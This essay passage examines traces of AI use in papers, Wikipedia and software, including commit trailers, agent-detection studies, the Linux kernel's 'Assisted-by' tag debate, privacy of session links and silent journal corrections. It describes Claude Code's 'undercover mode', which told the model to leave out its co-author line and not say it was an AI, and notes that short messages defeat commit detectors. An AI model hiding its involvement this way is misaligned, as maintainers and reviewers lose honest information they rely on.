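Leftover remarks expose only careless people. An author who rereads the text once and deletes "would you like me to make any changes?" escapes arXiv's rule, even if the paper has other problems. Someone who wants to preserve the traces can reply that readers need to know about carelessness, because AI text does most of its damage when nobody has checked it.

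Some evidence supports this reply. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but according to Zhao and colleagues they reject a disproportionate share of the manuscripts that contain invented references. Those manuscripts presumably had other faults that the moderators noticed. The *PLOS ONE* paper, with its muddled dates and ethics documents, fits the same pattern.

The reply fails for people who are careful only about appearances. Glynn warns that light proofreading is enough to remove the recognisable phrases but may leave invented information in place. He expects that as the phrases become better known, unscrupulous authors will put a little more effort into hiding them rather than a lot more into checking the text. The result can look like the flagged Wikipedia articles, which have tidy prose and cite real sources that don't support it. A leftover remark is therefore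 good evidence that nobody read the passage, but we can conclude very little from its absence.

Invented references are better than remarks in this respect, because an author has to find out which ones are invented before removing them. This takes some checking, though software can do it without anyone reading the papers. The check is becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that once a paper cites a non-existent work, the work can acquire its own entry in the databases that researchers and AI systems consult, so someone who looks it up later may conclude that it is real.

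Punishing authors for leftover traces can also be unfair. The *Toxins* authors used a chatbot to improve their English and forgot to delete a button label. Under a strict reading of arXiv's rule, they might have been banned for a year, while an author who invented a table and proofread it would not be punished. Researchers who write in a second language use chatbots more, so they have more chances to leave traces.

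A trace has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In Glynn's collection the evidence was printed in plain words, yet journals had corrected only 15 papers out of 500. He argues that journals should enforce their rules in the cases they can detect, because even careless authors would then have a reason to declare AI use, in case someone noticed. He compares this with conflicts of interest, which researchers learned to disclose once concealment had serious consequences. The comparison depends on a real chance of detection, which falls as authors learn which phrases to delete.

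Wiki Education uses weak evidence without treating it as proof. When the detector flags text, staff remove it from the live article and ask the contributor to verify each claim by quoting the source paragraph that supports it. If the contributor can do this, the text may go back, even if a chatbot helped write it. Since staff began to intervene in mid-2025, the share of student text that the detector flags has fallen from its spring 2025 peak to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Some of that fall could come from students learning to disguise chatbot text, since the organisation has no good way to measure what the detector misses. The method is also slow, which could make it hard to use on a larger scale. Wiki Education had 6,357 new editors to support in autumn 2025, while arXiv received more than six times as many papers in a single month.

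## What do AI coding agents leave in a project's history, and should it stay there?

A software project usually keeps a record of every change, whereas a reader of the library report sees only its final wording. Most projects use Git, a program that saves changes in commits. Each commit records its author, its date, the exact lines that changed and a message explaining why. Anyone with access can read this record back to the project's first day, so traces of AI use can last much longer in software than in most published text.

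Suppose the council also runs a website for its libraries, and a developer named Dana Reyes asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to correct the opening hours of the Eastgate library. The commit might look like this, with the email addresses left out:

```
commit 3f9c2ab
Author: Dana Reyes
Date:   Tue Sep 8 14:12:03 2026 +0100

    Fix opening hours shown for Eastgate library

The page showed the winter hours all year because it compared
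    a date with text. This change converts both values to dates
    first and adds tests for the two days when the hours change.

    - Convert season dates before comparing them
    - Add tests for 1 April and 1 October

    Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

The last line is an attribution trailer, a deliberate mark that Claude Code adds unless the user changes a setting. The message is also unusually long, which is an accidental trace. It describes in about 60 words a repair that many developers would record as "fix Eastgate hours".

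Agents leave other marks around the commit. An agent that runs on its maker's servers often commits under its own account. GitHub's agent uses the name Copilot, and Cognition's agent Devin uses `devin-ai-integration[bot]`. Agents usually work on a branch, a separate line of development, and some put their own name in its title, as in `copilot/fix-opening-hours`. Developers tend to delete the branch after accepting its changes, but GitHub still shows the name on the page of the pull request, the proposal to add those changes. Many projects also contain a file of standing instructions for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. This file shows that somebody expected agents to work on the project, but it doesn't connect an agent with any particular commit. Some tools add a link to the agent's work session, which can expose private material.

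Users can avoid nearly all of these marks:

| Mark | How a user can avoid it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's trailer | Replace it with any other text in the settings |
| Trailer from Cursor, an AI code editor | Turn it off; a company's administrators can also do this |
| Copilot's credit line in VS Code | Turn it off |
| Agent's own account | Run an agent on one's own computer and commit under one's own name |
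| Branch name | Rename the branch |
| Instruction file | Keep it out of the shared project |
| Long message | Ask for a short one, or rewrite it |

This is easy before the commit joins the shared project and awkward afterwards. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, its message and the identifier of the commit before it. If Reyes deleted the trailer a month later, that commit and every later one would get a new identifier, and everyone with a copy of the project would have to replace it. Few teams would do this to remove a credit line.

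A trailer can also disappear by accident. When a maintainer (someone who decides which changes a project accepts) squashes a pull request, combining its commits into one, they may write a new message that leaves the trailer out. Even a trailer that survives applies only to its own commit. Code that an agent co-authored in May may be mostly human work by July, because people often rework it.

### Can a detector find agents without their signatures?

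Researchers have mostly identified coding agents' commits by these marks, so they have counted only the use that developers leave visible. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the marks and tested whether the rest of the commit was enough to identify an agent.

One dispute illustrates the problem. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but none of its commits credited an agent, and the contributor said AI had helped only with autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. It isn't clear from the public record who was right.

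The team collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public projects, covering three periods of 15 months: one before AI coding assistants, one before agents, and one from June 2025 to August 2026. In the last period they found 169,761 commits by five agents, 83% of them by Claude Code. They recognised Claude Code by its commit trailer, and Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules by their accounts. They left out OpenAI's Codex because these rules don't identify its commits. After filtering out other automated accounts, they counted all commits without a recognised AI signature as human.

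The researchers deleted every line that credited an agent, linked to its website or came from its maker's templates, and replaced the remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained detectors on some projects and tested them on others, so that a detector couldn't succeed by learning one team's habits.

The clearest difference was in the commit messages. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans. The code differed much less. Human messages had also grown longer since 2020, which makes agents harder to identify. The study can't show how much of that growth came from undisclosed AI use.

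The usual score for a detector of this kind is the ROC AUC. The detector gives each commit a number, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher number than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. (The letters stand for the area under a curve, which plots the share of agent commits caught against the share of human commits wrongly flagged as the detector becomes less strict.) These are the main results, along with each detector's recall, which is the share of agent commits it caught:

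| What the detector used | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the message and the code | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| Words in the message alone | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| Words in the code alone | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |
| 32 measurements, such as message length | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |

Although the best detector had a high AUC of 0.859, two out of three commits it flagged were written by people, because agents had written only 5.9% of the test commits. Out of 100,000 commits, agents would have written 5,900 and people 94,100. The detector would catch about 2,930 of the agents' commits and wrongly flag about 5,900 human ones, or 6% of all human commits. If agents had written half of the commits, about 89% of those the detector flagged would have been theirs.

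Its likelihood ratio is about 8, twice that of the invented stock phrase in the archive example and a hundredth of the citation code's. A stricter cutoff didn't help much either. Of the 1% of commits that the 32-measurement detector scored highest, 31.6% were agents' work, and these were only about one in twenty of all agent commits.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a strong general model, did about as well as the trained detectors on the same sample of 4,000 commits. Given 16 labelled examples, it reached an AUC of 0.802. At the real share of agent commits, only 14.3% of the commits it flagged would have been written by agents. The best detectors of AI prose are far more reliable, probably because they have more evidence to use. A ten-word commit message contains little evidence, and code has to follow the rules of its language and the conventions of the project, whoever writes it.

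The true precision may be higher than 33%, because some of the "human" commits must be unsigned agent work. In AIDev, the public dataset from which the team chose its projects, 5% of the pull requests labelled human contained an agent's explicit identifier. If 3,000 of the 94,100 human commits above really came from agents whose users had switched the trailer off, and the detector flagged these as often as it flagged signed agent commits, about 1,490 of its 5,900 apparent mistakes would be correct detections and its precision would be 50%. But a developer who removes the trailer may also shorten the commit message, in which case the detector would miss more of these commits.

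The detectors mostly measured the size of a commit and its message. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had an AUC of 0.789, nearly as good as the one with 32 measurements. The team then compared each agent's commits with human commits of roughly the same size from the same project, month and programming language. For Claude Code, the 32-measurement detector's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and the word-based detector's fell to 0.600. Copilot remained somewhat easier to detect, with AUCs of 0.692 and 0.737 respectively. Telling Claude Code to write short messages and make small commits therefore removes most of what the detectors can find.

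### New agents and changing templates

A detector in real use will have to handle agents released after it was trained. To simulate this, Horikawa's team left one agent at a time out of the training data, together with every project in which it appeared. The 32-measurement detector then had an AUC of 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. The word-based detector, which had been the best, scored 0.524 for Claude Code, because the words it had learned from the other agents were almost no use.

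The scores for Cursor, Devin and Jules stayed at about 0.9, but the team had few of their commits, and these agents may simply write long messages as Claude Code does. The threshold was a worse problem than the ranking. When the team set it using the agents in the training data, the 32-measurement detector caught 0.5% of the unseen Claude Code commits.

Results also changed over time without any change to the detector. A version trained only on data from June 2025 scored 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The likely cause is a change in Copilot's templates. The share of its messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April before recovering. Somebody using this detector to track Copilot's popularity could have mistaken the formatting change for a drop in popularity.

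Newer training data helped in some cases. On the Claude Code commits of August 2026, the word-based detector scored 0.631 when its training data ended in June 2025 and 0.801 when the data ran through July 2026. Detector makers could therefore keep up with a known agent by retraining often, as long as some of that agent's users leave its trailer in place to provide new training examples.

### Telling five agents apart

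A study from January 2026 seems to contradict all this. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a program on 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The program identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) Ghaleb concluded that such fingerprints could reveal undisclosed AI work and help projects enforce their rules.

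The collection contained no human pull requests, though. The program only had to identify which of five agents had written each pull request, so the base-rate problem that made Horikawa's detectors fail didn't arise. It would attribute even Reyes's own handwritten code to one of the five agents.

The task was easier in other ways too. A pull request includes a title, a description and often several commits, so it offers much more evidence than a single commit. Ghaleb gave each part of the data the same mix of agents but didn't keep projects separate, so the program could learn from a project and then be tested on the same project. The agents also differ in obvious ways. Codex stood out mainly for its multi-line commit messages, and Cursor for the many bullet points and links in its descriptions.

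The headline figure also depends on Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. With each agent counted equally, the average F1 is about 89%. The program missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests, mostly by attributing them to Devin. The collection had only 458 examples from Claude Code, so more data might fix this.

Ghaleb later built a detector to tell agents' pull requests from people's. Horikawa and colleagues report that it scored 0.769 using commit messages, on a collection that was half human, where guessing would score about 0.5. Horikawa's team got a similar score on a similarly balanced sample, so the studies' results agree when the question is the same. A maintainer who already knows that an agent was involved can often work out which one, but can't reliably tell from an unsigned commit whether an agent was involved at all.

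### Two disputes over defaults

If readers can't tell from the code itself whether an agent wrote it, they have to rely on the trailers in the commit history. Most people never change a tool's defaults, so toolmakers decide much of what later readers will know.

According to Horikawa's team, VS Code falsely credited Copilot in April 2026 because of a default setting that changed in three consecutive releases. Turning the setting off again stopped new false credits, but people could correct commits they had already shared only by rewriting the project's history.

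If a project bans AI code, a false credit could lead a maintainer to reasonably reject a patch written without AI. False credits also distort research. Anyone measuring Copilot's use by its credit lines would have seen a sudden rise that spring, part of which did not reflect real use. Horikawa's team avoided this by identifying Copilot through its account.

The other dispute was about a missing credit. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, and readers found a feature called "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees using the agent on public projects. The feature instructed the model to keep internal information, such as the codenames of unreleased models, out of its commit messages and pull requests. It also told the model to leave out the co-author line and not to mention that it was an AI.

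Defenders saw this as a way to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's staff test models before release, and an agent that writes its own commit messages could easily publish a model's codename. Critics thought the company was secretly sending AI-written code to volunteers, who might have reviewed it differently or refused it if they had known.

Secrecy explains only part of the feature. The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" appears by default on ordinary customers' commits and reveals no codename, so Anthropic could have kept it and still hidden everything else. The instruction doesn't prove that anyone wanted to deceive maintainers, because a complete ban is simpler to write, and safer if the model is likely to get the details wrong. But whatever the motive, the maintainers received unmarked code. Any customer can also remove the line by changing a setting. The feature was awkward for Anthropic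 because its product adds the line to other people's commits by default, while its own staff had a mode that left it out.

### The Linux kernel's tag

The most thorough argument about these marks took place among developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone. Developers propose changes, called patches, by email, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide which to accept.

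The kernel's first rules on AI coding assistants came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, had pushed for them at a maintainers' summit the year before, and had promised to write them down without committing to enforce them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). A person must take full responsibility for each patch, and must certify under their own name that they have the right to submit it. The rules also asked for a tag giving the agent and the model version, with the example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. (The last two words are names of ordinary programs that check code.)

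In March, before the release, Bart Van Assche (2026) pointed out that the kernel's patch-checking script flagged the tag as a problem. By July the developers had fixed the script, but they hadn't agreed on what the tag was for.

On 1 July Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked why the kernel's history needed to record which product somebody had used. He complained that the history now worked like a "free advertising platform" for AI companies, and he saw no use for the information unless someone planned to publish statistics on the most popular models. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether because, he said, most people outside the core contributors ignored the rule. As a compromise he proposed `Assisted-by: LLM`, so that reviewers would still know to take care.

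Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with the two reasons he remembered for the detailed tag. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright grounds, developers could find the commits that might be affected. They could also trace a model's work if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet didn't know whether either would ever prove useful. He agreed that compliance was poor and thought the kernel project should either enforce the rule or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful." He had counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total.

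At that rate the tags would be a poor tool for the jobs Corbet described. Suppose agents had helped with 20% of the commits and 5% carried a tag. After a copyright ruling, a search for the tags would find a quarter of the affected commits, and the developers might wrongly treat the rest as safe. For security flaws, it is better to search the code for the flaw itself, since this also finds it in untagged commits and in code that people wrote. The copyright argument for tags is stronger, at least if a court objected to everything a model produces. If the court objected only to particular copied passages, the developers could search for those passages directly.

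Some maintainers were already removing the tags. Brauner's exchange with Jakub Kicinski on 2 July showed that Kicinski, who works on the kernel's networking code, used a script to delete them and keep advertisements out of that part of the history. Brauner had been rewriting them to "LLM" and said he might switch to deleting them. A contributor could therefore follow the rule and still end up with an unmarked commit, so a low count of tags was partly a result of maintainers' edits.

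Jeff Layton, another developer, had argued on 1 July that the kernel shouldn't collect data without a clear purpose, and that dropping the tag would be better than weakening it. On 2 July he proposed a patch to delete the requirement, which started the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). In that thread, Laurent Pinchart pointed out that another kernel document also asked contributors to disclose such tools, and wanted to keep a reminder of this if the tag was removed.

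Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected to Layton's patch in the same thread. He wanted to know that an LLM had been involved so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he already found the tag useful for many patches. He didn't care about the model's name, and told contributors to make one up if they liked. If he suspected someone had left out the tag, he could ask, and a contributor who lied would be responsible for the lie.

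This is a sensible defence of a rule that nobody can enforce by inspecting commits. Detectors can't show that an agent wrote an unsigned commit, so a project has to ask people, and a written rule means that someone who leaves out the disclosure is giving a false answer. But this defence only supports a short tag. Both uses on Corbet's list need the model's name, which `Assisted-by: LLM` leaves out. In a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), Theodore Ts'o also argued for omitting the name because some developers might be using unreleased products whose names weren't public. Defenders of undercover mode raised the same worry, and the short tag would have addressed it while still disclosing the AI.

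Other developers thought that how much an AI tool had helped mattered more than whether it had helped at all. One suggested adding a comment to the tag, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily learn to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` by itself. This is the most informative version anyone proposed, because a reviewer would treat an AI-translated message very differently from an AI-designed feature. It would also require the most from contributors, who were already ignoring a simpler rule.

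Brauner then objected that if the tag helps only with the review, there is no reason to store it in the history, because the review is over by the time the commit gets there. This objection probably did most to decide the matter. He thought each part of the kernel should make its own rules. In another message, someone raised the idea of putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The cover letter doesn't become part of the Git history, and it has room to explain how somebody used the tool. The reply was that a standard tag is much clearer and easier.

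### What the kernel decided

On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted Brauner's short tag as a formal patch. He was nervous about applying it without a consensus and asked whether it would persuade maintainers to stop stripping tags. Several developers approved the patch.

By October, Levin, who had written the original rule, was proposing to remove it. He had counted 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3, and about 10% had a tag, although developers believe AI use is much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately left the tag out, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal.

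The rise from 5% to 10% in a few months could mean that more people were obeying the rule, or only that more were using AI. Nobody knows the true number of AI-assisted commits, so the tags can't show which. Claude Code's trailer alone appeared on about 11% of the commits that Horikawa's team tested from August 2026. The projects differ, but one product's default marked about the same share of commits as the kernel's rule covering every AI tool. This suggests that attribution works better when software adds it than when people have to remember it.

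LWN, a news site that covers the kernel closely, reported that the maintainers had agreed to drop the tag but still wanted to know how people had made each patch, and that the suggestion was to put this in the cover letter (quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux*, 2026). Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, thought the removal was certain to go ahead. But as of 16 October, the developers had not merged Levin's patch, and the kernel's separate document asking contributors to disclose generated content was to remain unchanged.

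Pinchart still argued for clear expectations about AI use, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say, saw this as a step towards restricting tools and replied sharply, "We're not going to make stupid rules". He suggested that by the same logic developers should have to give up compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, to prove that they understood their work. The comparison fits a ban on AI better than it fits a tag, because asking people to name a tool doesn't stop them from using it. The kernel's example tag also already named ordinary checking programs.

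A better reason for dropping the tag is that it was about to stop telling reviewers anything useful. Posch reports that in August Kicinski announced a budget for using Meta's LLMs to review patches and to write and edit commit messages, with several leading models checking each patch. If an LLM has checked every patch and suggested changes to many of them, a strict reading of "Assisted-by: LLM" would put the tag on nearly every patch.

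LPAR's author objects that once the tag is gone, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a serious defect came from AI-written code. The cover letters will partly solve this, because the kernel's mailing lists have public archives. But someone investigating a defect years later would have to find the right email and read a free-form description, whereas a tag would be searchable and appear beside the commit. The loss matters more to researchers comparing defects in AI and human code than to the people fixing a defect, who have to understand the code whoever wrote it.

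The same post warns that unmarked AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the US, where the Copyright Office asks applicants to separate human work from AI-generated material. This seems exaggerated, because the tag never showed which lines in a commit an AI had written and so couldn't have separated the two. Git history also dates every line, which shows that much of the kernel predates ChatGPT.

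Horikawa's team recommends a different solution: having the agent record its involvement in signed commit metadata that survives editing and squashing. This would keep the clutter Brauner disliked out of commit messages, and contributors wouldn't have to remember a rule. But it wouldn't cover code that somebody copies out of a chat window. It also wouldn't resolve Layton's objection, because the kernel's developers have not yet found a definite use for even a reliable record of which model wrote which commit.

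## Why do people remove traces, and what does removal cost?

A printed library report looks the same whatever reason a council officer had for deleting "turn0search3" from the draft. The officer may have taken it for a typing error, wanted to keep a conversation private, worried about what colleagues would think of using a chatbot, or known that nobody had checked the visitor figures.

### What traces disclose about their users

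Privacy is a good reason to remove traces that contain the user's own words, but a poor one to remove a code like turn0search3, which shows only that somebody used a chatbot, as more than a billion people do.

ComfyUI, a program for generating images, normally saves the workflow for each picture inside the picture file. According to ComfyUI's *Workflow metadata*, the file can hold both the prompt (the user's instructions) and the whole sequence of steps. Anyone who opens the file in the program can rebuild the process, which artists find useful for repeating or sharing their methods. But this information isn't visible in the picture, so a user who posts it may not realise that the file also contains the name of the person they asked the model to draw, or a description of a client's unannounced product. The workflow presumably also records the names of the user's own files, since ComfyUI warns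 that renaming an input picture can stop a recovered workflow from working.

The recipe is weaker evidence than it looks. *Stable Diffusion Prompt Reader*, a free tool that finds prompts in images from many generators, can also edit a prompt or add one to another image. According to ComfyUI, the data are not a digital signature and don't prove who made a file. Removing the recipe before publishing therefore protects the user a good deal and does other people little harm. A missing recipe isn't suspicious either, because other programs often drop the data when they resave an image.

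Links left by coding agents can expose a working conversation. Every commit by GitHub's Copilot agent names the person who set the task, and since March 2026 it has also linked permanently to the full record of the session, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The record covers the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, as GitHub's *Manage and track agents* explains, so colleagues can find out why it made a change. It could also describe an unfixed security hole. The risk depends on who can open the record, and a team that later makes its project public would publish the links along with the code.

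Claude Code adds a similar link to some commits. Some of these links come from Remote Control, which lets users steer an agent on their own computer from a phone or browser. While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the user's messages, the agent's replies and its actions, according to Anthropic's *Remote Control*. Sessions that connect automatically appear only in the user's own account, so a stranger who follows a link to one should find nothing. A developer can delete the link and keep the credit line beside it, which protects the conversation without hiding the AI's part in the work.

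The officer could also disclose too much by trying to be open. Suppose the library report had a footnote linking to the whole chat. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, anyone with a link to a shared Claude chat can read a snapshot of it without an account. Attached files stay private, but the messages are visible, and so are any figures Claude took from bank accounts the user had linked. The officer might have mentioned in the chat which branch the council was thinking of closing. Turning off sharing disables the link but doesn't remove copies others have made. A one-line statement that the officer used Claude would have revealed much less, although the full chat would let readers judge how much of the report Claude wrote.

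### Names in files and dots on paper

Ordinary word processors identify people too, because they usually save a user's name in a document's properties, often with the name of whoever saved it last. The council's file might therefore name a junior officer who only fixed the page numbers. Such names can also help solve crimes. In 2005 police in Wichita, Kansas, traced the serial killer Dennis Rader partly through a disk he had sent to a television station. The properties of a document on the disk included his first name and the name of his church.

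Printers provide the best-known precedent for marks that identify people without their knowledge. Many colour laser printers add a faint, repeating pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page, which manufacturers introduced to help governments trace counterfeit money. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

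In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret US intelligence report, and outside researchers read the printer's serial number and the printing date from the tracking dots on the page. The government charged Reality Winner, a contractor, with leaking the report. According to the FBI, investigators found her through records of who had printed the report and through her emails to the site. They may not have used the dots, but they could have, and the same kind of dots would identify a counterfeiter or someone who printed a complaint about an employer.

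Most accidental AI traces are much less intrusive than printer tracking dots, because they identify a product that many people use rather than one machine. A session link or a saved prompt is closer to the dots, especially if the user doesn't know it is there. The dots are also worse in that the printer's owner usually can't turn them off. People have good reason to remove a trace that identifies a person or exposes private material, and they can still say plainly that they used AI.

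### Ordinary editing and credit

Many deletions are good editing. *Editing AI-Assisted Writing for Substance and Voice* (2025) describes a conference recap that calls the event a "resounding success" without giving readers much reason to believe it. Changing the phrase to "a great success" would remove a sign of AI writing but leave the sentence just as empty. It is better to look for evidence, such as how many people came, which makes the stock phrase unnecessary. The essay treats such habits as faults whether a person or an AI wrote the text, since they don't establish authorship.

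The officer could do the same with the library report by replacing "a pivotal moment" with the number of readers who returned after the branch reopened. Nobody needs to tell the public about changes to a draft. The edit also removes little evidence, because one stock phrase shows little about a single report. Deleting turn0search3 loses more, so the officer should first find the web page it stood for.

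Developers also delete credit lines for ordinary reasons. VelvetShark, in *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author*, mentions personal projects, contribution rules at work, and not wanting an AI to appear among a project's contributors. In a personal project with no other readers, the line is useful only to the owner. A rule at work is harder to judge without details, because deleting the line complies with a rule that only standardizes commit messages but hides a breach of a rule that bans AI code. VelvetShark ends by admitting that Claude still helped and calling this "your little secret", so even deleting the line for tidiness can involve some concealment.

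### Fear of accusation

People who expect others to think less of them for using AI have a reason to remove its traces even when they have done nothing careless. *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* removed an opinion article by the academic Cath Ellis after reporters found that she had prepared it with Microsoft Copilot without telling the newspapers. Ellis said she had used Copilot to structure her own notes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512*. The newspapers objected to her undisclosed use of Copilot, so deleting the signs would have made her position worse if anyone had found out. But other writers may decide to hide the signs better, especially since disclosure can also reduce readers' trust.

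People who never used a chatbot have a stronger case for avoiding suspicious words. Wikipedia's editors note that writers may change how they write to avoid accusations, as Jenny Campbell did when she gave up em dashes. This may protect the writer, but it can increase suspicion of people who still use those words. In the archive example, where AI made one report in five, half of the reports containing the stock phrase were AI-made. If half of the human writers who would have used the phrase avoided it out of fear, that share would rise to two-thirds. An officer who had never heard that the phrase was suspicious would then face more suspicion than before. Chatbot users also delete well-known words, which lowers the share, and if they dropped the phrase at the same rate as human writers, it would return to half.

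Accusers can also blame the wrong tool. The publisher Sage retracted a 2022 paper partly because, it said, a language model had produced the paper's "tortured phrases". These are clumsy substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, could reproduce the phrases with Spinbot, an older program that rewords text, but not with language models. ChatGPT also came out months after the paper. Sage corrected its notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases*. The correction didn't clear the paper, since such phrases are a possible sign of plagiarism. But Cabanac could test the accusation only because the odd wording was still in the paper.

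### When does a deletion become concealment?

A person who deletes a trace may have several motives at once, so asking about motives is often fruitless. An officer who removes the chat link from the library report may want to protect the council's plans for its branches and also be relieved that nobody will see how much the chatbot wrote. The motives for Anthropic's "undercover mode" were similarly mixed. It kept unreleased model names out of public commits and also left out the AI credit.

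It is more useful to ask whether the person owed somebody the information and, if so, gave it in another way. A novelist who removes a chatbot's remark from a first draft owes nobody an explanation at that stage, but a scientist submitting a paper to a journal that requires a declaration of AI use does. If the scientist deletes "Regenerate response" and adds a sentence about using ChatGPT, readers learn more than the button label would have told them. Without that sentence, the deletion hides a breach of the journal's rules.

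It also matters whether the person checked the text before removing the code. Afterward, readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether a figure was checked, so it helps to have drafts or an older published version to compare.

### Silent corrections in journals

By the time a published text is changed, readers may have relied on it. The usual practice is to attach a notice explaining what changed and why, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*. In March 2024 René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a 2016 paper. He raised the problem on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published work. A month later the journal had replaced the figure without a notice. It published one in July, after he complained.

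Aquarius and four other investigators then searched for more cases. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) reported 131 "stealth corrections", articles published between 2005 and 2024 that had changed without any sign to readers. The total is a poor guide to how common the practice is. One journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, published 76 of the articles, according to Retraction Watch's *Stealth corrections*. The investigators also probably missed most cases, because somebody has to have seen both versions to notice a change.

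Five articles had contained the label "Regenerate response". Glynn's *Academ-AI* (2024) describes what happened to each of them, and all five date from 2023.

| Article | What happened besides deleting the label | What readers could see in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of emotion recognition, *Information Fusion* | The first author confirmed using ChatGPT; the journal added an acknowledgement, and later a formal notice | The disclosure and the notice |
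| Study of nicotine in mice, *Toxicology* | The first author confirmed using AI tools | Nothing about AI |
| Study of cyberbullying in Bengali, *Natural Language Processing Journal* | Nothing | Nothing about AI |
| Study of online learning, *Journal of Engineering Researcher and Lecturer* | The journal added a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading, which later disappeared too | Nothing about AI |
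| Editorial, *African Security Review* | The journal added a note about "minor changes" | The note, which doesn't mention AI |

The online learning paper is the oddest of these cases. For a time, readers could learn more from the statement than from the original label, because the statement explained what the AI had done. Then the journal removed that explanation too. Anyone who first opened the paper after that would have had no reason to ask about AI.

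Elsevier, which publishes the first three journals in the table, told Retraction Watch, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice". A notice eventually appeared in the emotion recognition case, but Glynn found none in the other two. Predatory Publishing's *Elsevier changed a published paper without any explanation* describes a similar case, in which the journal deleted the label after somebody raised it on PubPeer but didn't add the required declaration. It points out that two people could then cite the same article after reading different versions. Elsevier's *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy* allows editors to retract papers for breaking journal rules. Undeclared use of a chatbot may not be serious enough for retraction, but after a silent deletion readers can't tell whether an editor considered it.

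When a journal removes a trace from an article, a public notice preserves the evidence. The bladder treatment paper in *Toxins* no longer contains the label, but the published correction still lets anyone learn what happened, count the case, or decide to check the references. For the nicotine study, that information remains only in PubPeer comments and Glynn's list, which most readers of the article will never see.

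Notices have their own defects. *Toxins* didn't add a declaration to the article. *Resources Policy* put the chatbot's text in brackets and left it there. The *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* announced that it had updated a paper's acknowledgements to disclose the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found neither the disclosure nor any change to the chatbot's wording. A retraction notice in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* mentioned only "nonstandard phrases", which may be a veiled reference to the button label. These notices are still better than silence because Glynn could compare each one with its article and find the fault.

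### Which changes are too small to announce?

Publishers could reasonably object that a notice for every misplaced word would make the important ones hard to find. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, told Retraction Watch that she is happy for journals to make harmless fixes silently, as happened when she forgot her middle initial on one of her own papers. She wants a complete public version history, with clear rules about which changes also need a notice. But she called the removal of chatbot remarks particularly concerning.

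The later update, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026), describes a case that helps explain why deleting a button label can matter, even though the label adds nothing to a paper's argument. The publisher MDPI silently moved 16 articles out of special issues, which are themed collections with their own editors. The move changed no scientific content, but each article had an editor of its special issue among its authors. A directory of open-access journals can remove journals whose special issues contain too many such papers, and moving the articles lowered the proportion. MDPI maintains that this isn't a correction because the scientific record stays the same. Deleting "Regenerate response" is similar, since it leaves the science alone but removes the visible sign that an author broke a rule.

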